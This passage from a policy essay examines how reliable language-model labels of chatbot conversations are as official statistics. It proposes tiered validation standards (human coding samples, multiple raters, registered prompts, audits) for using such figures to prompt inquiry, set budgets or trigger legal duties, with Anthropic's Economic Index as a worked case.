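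The coding workload is a smaller problem for common categories. At five minutes a conversation, one coder needs about 83 hours to code 1,000 conversations, and using two coders doubles the hours. Measuring a change to within one percentage point requires 11,300 conversations per period, or about 940 hours for one coder. A large company could afford that, but the hours multiply if it wants equally precise figures for each language or age group. The coded sample also has to be recent. Gligorić and colleagues warn that their method can give misleading results when the texts change over time, as chats do with every new product.

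Human coding would be too expensive and too invasive of privacy for a category as rare as acute distress. Coders would have to read the chats of more than half a million people, nearly all of whom were never in distress, to measure the false-positive rate precisely enough, and users seem unlikely to agree to that.

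## What standards would make such monitoring fit to inform governance?

A figure with a five-point bias can still give a ministry good reason to run a survey, but it would be a poor basis for a retraining budget and a worse one for fining a company. How much checking a figure needs therefore depends on what people do with it, and there is surprisingly little public evidence about how they use such figures.

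### Who uses these figures?

The 2023 exposure scores have probably spread furthest. Lund and colleagues at Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, mapped a sample of studies from 2024 to 2026 that build on the scores, and classed the institutions behind them as academic, research, industry or government. One of these studies, a 2026 report on how AI may change people's routes into better jobs, uses the scores only through two later studies. Its readers would have to trace the scores back through those studies to find the original paper's warning that a list of tasks may describe a job badly.

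The scores also work less well outside the United States, because they are based on American occupational categories. A Danish study of chatbots at work used them to choose which occupations to follow. It had to convert the American codes into international ones, and could include only occupations with a clean match. A British analysis of jobs, pay and hours needed a similar conversion. Some workers have no score at all. Lund and colleagues point out that O*NET has no separate category for data workers, even though AI systems depend on their labour, which companies often move to poorer countries. A government that used the scores to decide who gets help would leave these workers out.

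Caveats can disappear at any step. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) describes the same problem in AI-written summaries of official figures, which may leave out the reference period, a note about a revision or an explanation of the method.

Lund and colleagues mainly complain that work aimed at policymakers keeps using the 2023 scores while better measures circulate mostly among researchers. But their map shows only which studies used the scores, not whether any policy decision relied on them. Northwestern University reports that governments and international organisations use AI-generated exposure scores to forecast disruption and build training programmes, but does not say which ones do. Yin noticed how unstable the scores were while helping workforce programmes in Maine and Virginia adapt to a changing labour market. Her account shows that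 such programmes want this kind of evidence, but not that either state relied on the scores.

A few direct uses are easier to identify. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents uses language models to identify which news stories count as incidents, and Skills England used one to rate how important each skill is to each occupation. In a memorandum published on 1 April 2026, Anthropic agreed to share Economic Index data with the Australian government to help it track AI adoption and its economic effects. The Australian Government (2026) describes the memorandum as a statement of shared understanding and intent.

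According to Capital Brief's *Anthropic signs MOU with federal government to collaborate on AI*, the data sharing will focus at first on natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services, and the index ranks Australia seventh of 116 countries for AI use. That ranking only counts traffic, whereas a figure for agriculture depends on which conversations Claude classifies as being about farm work.

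On this evidence, few governments rely on figures based on a language model's labels, and no law seems to make a legal duty depend on such figures. Governments can therefore still set the standards before much money or legal force depends on them.

### The rules on offer

Researchers have written checklists for their own studies. *OLAF* lists six things to consider: the reliability of each rater, consensus among raters, how their labels are combined, drift, documentation, and calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right). Researchers choose the ones that suit their task. *OLAF* is a position paper, and its proposals still need empirical testing. It also warns that when experts can't agree on the right answer, the probabilities a model attaches to its labels are unsuitable for safety-critical or compliance-sensitive uses.

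Baumann and colleagues want researchers to report every model, version, prompt and setting they tried, explain how they chose among them, and release the human and model labels along with their code. They also want researchers to register their hypotheses, selection criteria and planned robustness checks before they start. A review of 93 papers on labelling social science texts with language models shows why they think these steps are necessary. Of these papers, 85 recommended using the models, at least under certain conditions, but 48 of the 85 disregarded validation. Only a handful of the 93 mentioned that labelling errors could lead to false conclusions.

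A company could easily register its method by publishing the model, the prompt and the counting rules before it draws next quarter's sample, although it could not release the labels of private chats as freely as a political scientist releases the labels of speeches. Running several prompts over a million chats costs little, so without a registered method outsiders cannot tell whether the company published its first result or chose the one it preferred.

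The UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) requires producers of official statistics to quantify error, including bias, where possible. When they plan to change a method, they must warn users, explain the size of the effect, and where possible recalculate earlier figures so that the series stays consistent. For a labelling model, this means having the old and new versions label the same sample. Producers must also announce release dates in advance, a rule that would stop a company from holding back a figure until a convenient moment.

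The Code classifies figures by how far statisticians have tested them. "Official statistics in development" is a temporary label for figures that producers are still testing with users. "Accredited official statistics" have passed a review by the Office for Statistics Regulation, which can withdraw the accreditation. Companies can voluntarily apply the Code's principles and publish a statement of how they do so, but that statement does not undergo the independent review that accreditation requires.

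A separate part of the Code covers public bodies that quote any figures, including those from outside research and economic models. These bodies must not select convenient figures or present figures with undue certainty, and they must explain important limitations. The regulator may investigate how a public body uses research but doesn't judge the research itself. Under these rules, a minister who announced that AI threatens only 3% of occupations, without mentioning that another model's ratings give 51%, would struggle to defend the claim.

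International guidance is more general. The UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* emphasises professional independence, transparency and equal access, and mentions the growing use of AI. A company that measures the effects of its own product can be transparent but not independent. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) has published a framework for statistical organisations that use AI. The Living Library's *Responsible AI for official statistics framework* summarises its principles as fairness, accountability, transparency and validity, with guidelines and examples for each.

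These rules mostly concern how to produce and report a figure, while Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, focus more on what it means. They argue that measuring the capabilities, behaviour and effects of generative AI is a social science problem, and they adapt a four-level framework from political science. For "dependence on a chatbot", the background concept is everything people mean by dependence. The systematised concept is one explicit definition tied to observable signs, such as cancelling plans with friends to keep chatting. The instrument is whatever produces the numbers, here a codebook and a model, and the measurements are the results.

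People who know nothing about prompts can debate the definition if it is kept separate from the instrument. Workers, unions and labour economists could debate whether pasting error messages back into a chat counts as automation, a question that Anthropic's researchers decided for the Economic Index. A statistics office could then publish the agreed definition, and companies could apply it to their own chats.

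Wallach and colleagues also argue that comparing labels with a human-coded dataset is not enough to establish validity. They describe other checks, including whether a measure can be distinguished from measures of different things. A dependence score that rose and fell exactly with hours of use would add no information beyond those hours. Another check is what happens once people start using the measure. Because an instrument that is valid in one context may not be valid in another, researchers need to check it again for each new use. For example, checking Claude's labels on chats that users submitted as feedback doesn't establish how well it labels the chats of Australian farmers.

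| Standard | Written for | Most useful requirement | Main gap for monitoring AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OLAF* | Software engineering researchers | Relabelling a fixed set of expert-coded items after any change | The suggested 50 to 100 items are too few to detect small shifts |
| Baumann and colleagues | Researchers testing hypotheses | Registering choices in advance and reporting every model and prompt | Designed for single studies, not continuing series |
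| Wallach and colleagues | Anyone evaluating generative AI | An explicit definition, and fresh validation in each context | No minimum sample or acceptable error |
| UK Statistics Authority | Official statisticians, and public bodies that quote figures | Estimates of error and bias, and consistent back series | Voluntary for companies |
| UNECE framework, as summarised by The Living Library | Statistical organisations | Principles for the responsible use of AI | Companies are outside its audience |

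### How much checking for which use?

None of these standards links the amount of evidence to a particular decision, though Wallach and colleagues say that high-stakes uses need stronger evidence. Similarly, Fang and colleagues say that researchers should decide before they start how closely a model must match human labels for their intended use.

What matters for a decision is the distance between the estimate and the point at which the decision would change. Call this distance $d$. If people code a random sample of $n$ items to correct the model's share, the 95% margin of error is smaller than $d$ when

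$$n > \frac{3.84 \times V}{d^2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the model's errors. In the earlier table of 1,000 conversations, $V$ was 0.1475. Suppose that a ministry will expand a training scheme if more than 40% of conversations are automated. If the corrected share is 47%, about 120 coded conversations are enough. If it is 42%, the ministry needs about 1,400, and if it is 41%, about 5,700. The distance is unknown until somebody has measured the share, so a sensible plan is to code about 1,000 conversations and settle in advance when to code more.

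For the same reason, a budget based on such ratings needs several raters. In a hypothetical state with a million workers spread evenly over occupations, a training grant of 2,000 dollars for each worker at high risk would cost 60 million dollars under the model that rates 3% of occupations as high risk, and just over a billion under the model that rates 51% as high risk. The table sets out minimum standards for three kinds of use. Its numbers are judgements based on the error sizes in earlier sections.

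| | Prompting further inquiry | Informing a budget or forecast | Triggering a legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference sample | About 150 items from similar material, with errors in each direction | About 1,000 random items from the material itself, for each period and each group in a comparison | A fresh random sample, with two independent coders per item, large enough for the whole error range to clear the legal threshold |
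| Raters | One model, plus another developer's model on a subsample | At least three models from different developers, one of them open-weight, with all results published | The same, with models and prompts that the regulator approves in advance |
| Change of labelling model | A notice next to the figure | Both models on at least 10,000 of the same items, the size of the gap, and a revised back series | No change without the regulator's approval and an overlap sample |
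| Prompts and error ranges | The prompt and a rough range | The prompt, registered in advance, and a corrected estimate with a 95% range | The same, after public consultation on the definition |
| Independent relabelling | Outsiders can try the prompt on public texts | An outside team relabels a sample in a secure system | An independent body relabels and recodes a sample, and the company can contest the result |

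A new estimate can be worth publishing without meeting any of these standards, but it should be labeled with the use it is fit for. If two models disagree on a tenth of the 10,000 items in the overlap sample, the standard error of the gap between their estimates is about 0.3 percentage points.

For rare categories such as acute distress, checking a sample of the flagged cases is enough to prompt an inquiry, but it gives only a minimum count. Exposure scores are harder to check because human raters can only guess how much time AI would save, so their ratings aren't a reliable reference. A ministry could use the scores to rank broad groups of occupations if several models agreed on the order and survey data supported it, but it shouldn't use them to estimate how many workers are at risk.

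The legal standard is so strict partly because a threshold gives the company a reason to shift its figures. Suppose a law required a chatbot company to act once 0.10% of its users were in acute distress in a given week. Under the error rates considered earlier, a reported 0.15% could mean a true share from 0.06% to 0.30%, so nobody could tell whether the company had passed the threshold. The company could also bring its reported figure below 0.10% by making its classifier slightly stricter, and could truthfully say that the change reduced false alarms.

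Requiring the whole error range to exceed the threshold protects companies from wrong accusations, but it also misses some that are above it. Legislators can reduce this problem by making the first duty light. For example, they could require a company with a high figure to open its records to a regulator, whose own coders would establish the facts before any heavier duty applied.

### One figure, tried at each level

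Anthropic's Economic Index put automated use at 45% of consumer app conversations in November 2025, down 4 points from August. Anthropic also publishes the split between augmentation and automation for every US state and hundreds of occupations, so officials could easily use it in a local plan.

The 45% figure almost meets the standard for prompting further inquiry. Anthropic publishes its classification prompt and disclosed the change of labelling model, though only in a footnote. If the newer model errs as often as the one whose labels Handa and colleagues checked by hand, and all its errors mistake the same category for the other, the true share lies between about 36% and 54%. That is precise enough to show that handing over whole tasks is a large part of how people use Claude, and a labour ministry could reasonably decide to ask workers about it. To meet the standard fully, Anthropic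 would have to report how many errors went each way and have another company's model label a subsample.

The 4-point fall doesn't pass even at this level, because Anthropic didn't show how much of it came from the change of labelling model.

The figure fails on nearly every row for use in a budget or forecast. The hand-checked conversations came from users who had submitted feedback, every rater was a Claude model, and the figure has no error range. Coding 2,000 randomly chosen conversations in each period would give a margin of error of about 2.4 points on the change, enough to distinguish a 4-point fall from no change. At five minutes a conversation, that would take each coder about 170 hours per period, which is a fair amount of work but not extraordinary, and getting permission to read the conversations would be harder.

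Coding 1,000 conversations for each of Australia's four sectors would take one person more than 330 hours. Ordinary random selection also wouldn't work, because if one conversation in 1,000 concerned farming, a random 1,000 would contain about one. Fang and colleagues advise researchers who plan to compare groups to draw a separate reference sample for each. But if Claude's labels decide which conversations belong to farming, the sample will miss farming conversations that Claude labeled as something else, so coders would also need to check a sample from outside the category.

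Even if every label were correct, the result would be a share of Claude conversations, but a budget planner needs to know about jobs. Claude's users aren't a random sample of workers, and one conversation may replace a minute of work or a week of it. The planner could use this share in a forecast alongside a workforce survey, but not on its own.

Such monitoring is nowhere near fit to trigger a legal duty, and better labelling wouldn't be enough to change that. If a law imposed duties based on "automated use", the company and the regulator would mainly argue about the definition, such as whether the "Feedback Loop" pattern counts.

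### Too strict or too loose?

These requirements could leave governments with no data. Nobody obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to publish usage figures, and a company that publishes none avoids criticism of its methods. If ministries ignored all figures below the standard required for budgets, companies would most likely publish fewer figures rather than improve them. AI products also change within months, so a series that had passed every check could describe a product that people had stopped using.

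Wallach and colleagues answer a similar objection, that existing evaluations are good enough, by arguing that evaluations which "kind of work" no longer suffice once AI systems are widely used. That is a good argument against relying on rough measures indefinitely, but a weaker one against using them at the start, when the alternative may be anecdotes.

Weak rules also do a less visible harm by letting a company's model settle questions that ought to be open. Anthropic's *Economics* describes the team's aim as producing reliable data to guide policy. The company holds the chats, defines automation and supplies the model that rates the chats, and it also takes part in the policy debate. *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the money will support research trials and evaluations of public policies that Anthropic considers promising. On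 the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for better data on job displacement, and for measures such as a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

Amodei may be right about all of this, and nothing suggests that Anthropic has adjusted its figures to fit his claims. But a government that took its facts about automation from one AI company would rely on that company's definitions and customers, and would have no way to find a mistake the company had missed.

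It would be better to regulate how figures are used and leave publication free. The UK's standards for public bodies already work this way, since they apply to whoever quotes a number, regardless of who produced it. Under such a rule, Anthropic could go on publishing its index, and a minister could cite it as a reason to investigate but not as the basis for a spending formula. The main difficulty is that figures come to be used for new purposes without anyone deciding that they should, as happened with the 2023 scores. Publishing a range such as "36% to 54%" would help, because the uncertainty stays with the figure when somebody copies it, while a footnote is easily lost.

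Lund and colleagues advise governments to rely less on prediction and to favour policies that would be worthwhile however AI develops, such as stronger worker protections and early-warning systems. Errors in any single score matter less for these policies. But they also recommend preparing plans for different scenarios, with clear triggers for starting each one. Because a trigger is a threshold on a figure, these plans require more accurate measurement. If a trigger releases money automatically, the figure behind it needs to meet at least the standard for budgets.

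### Letting outsiders in

Outside researchers could do most independent relabelling without reading any chats, even when only the company may hold them. They could use a secure system like the one in which OpenAI's researchers matched messages to users' occupations. They would submit their own prompt or an open-weight model, and the system would run it on the stored chats and release only totals for groups above a minimum size. The researchers could test in days how much a published share depends on the rater, or use their own definition of automation.

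This kind of access doesn't show which rater is right, because people have to read the conversations to determine that. A national statistics office may be best placed to do this, since such offices already handle confidential information about people and businesses under rules like those in the UK Code. The company could ask a random sample of users for consent and pass the conversations of those who agree to the office's coders, who would label them without seeing Claude's or ChatGPT's labels. Refusals would still bias the sample, but the office could report how many people refused and how their usage differed.

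An auditor could check whether the company ran the prompt it had registered, whether its sample was random, and whether it labelled the chats with several models and published only one result. Neither relabelling nor human coding would reveal these things. An audit wouldn't show that the labels measure automation, because a company could follow a badly designed procedure perfectly and pass.

The terms on which researchers get access matter as much as the technology. If a company chooses the researchers and can end the arrangement at any time, those who keep their access may be the ones whose findings it tolerates. A fixed term, an outside panel to select projects, and a right to publish without the company's approval would reduce that risk. Governments have some leverage to secure better terms. Australia, for instance, could require outsiders to relabel a sample before it uses the index in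 official documents.

### Payrolls, surveys and layoff reports

Governments can also collect data without language models. In the United States, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025) announced a bill that would make major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would compile them in a public report. Members of the House introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in June 2026, according to *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, 2026).

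Such reports would count actual job losses, which chat transcripts cannot do. But "AI-related" is also a label, and employers would assign it. A firm that cut staff because sales had fallen might blame AI to seem forward-looking, while a firm that replaced staff with AI might give another reason to avoid bad publicity. The law would need a codebook with clear rules for layoffs with more than one cause, and the Department of Labor would need to check some of the reports. The reports would also miss effects other than layoffs, such as a firm no longer hiring graduates.

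Payroll records come from employers' actual payments and show hiring as well as job losses, but they don't show why employment changed. To connect a fall in employment to AI, researchers usually compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, so the analysis again uses the models' ratings of exposure, as in the British study of pay and job adverts.

Surveys can ask people whether they used AI for a task, how long it took and whether the result was any good. They are slow, and their answers depend on what people remember and how they understand "AI". But these errors have different causes from a model's labelling errors, so agreement between a survey and a model is stronger evidence than agreement between two models. An official survey could include a few questions that match the companies' categories, such as whether the respondent last used a chatbot for work. If the survey results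 and the chat labels moved in opposite directions for several quarters, a statistics office would know that at least one of them needed attention.

These checks work only if researchers don't use the model's ratings to choose what to check. The Danish researchers used the 2023 scores to choose which occupations to follow, which was reasonable for studying work where chatbots were likely to matter. A survey meant to test the scores also has to include low-scoring occupations, because that is where researchers would find tasks the model wrongly rated as unexposed.
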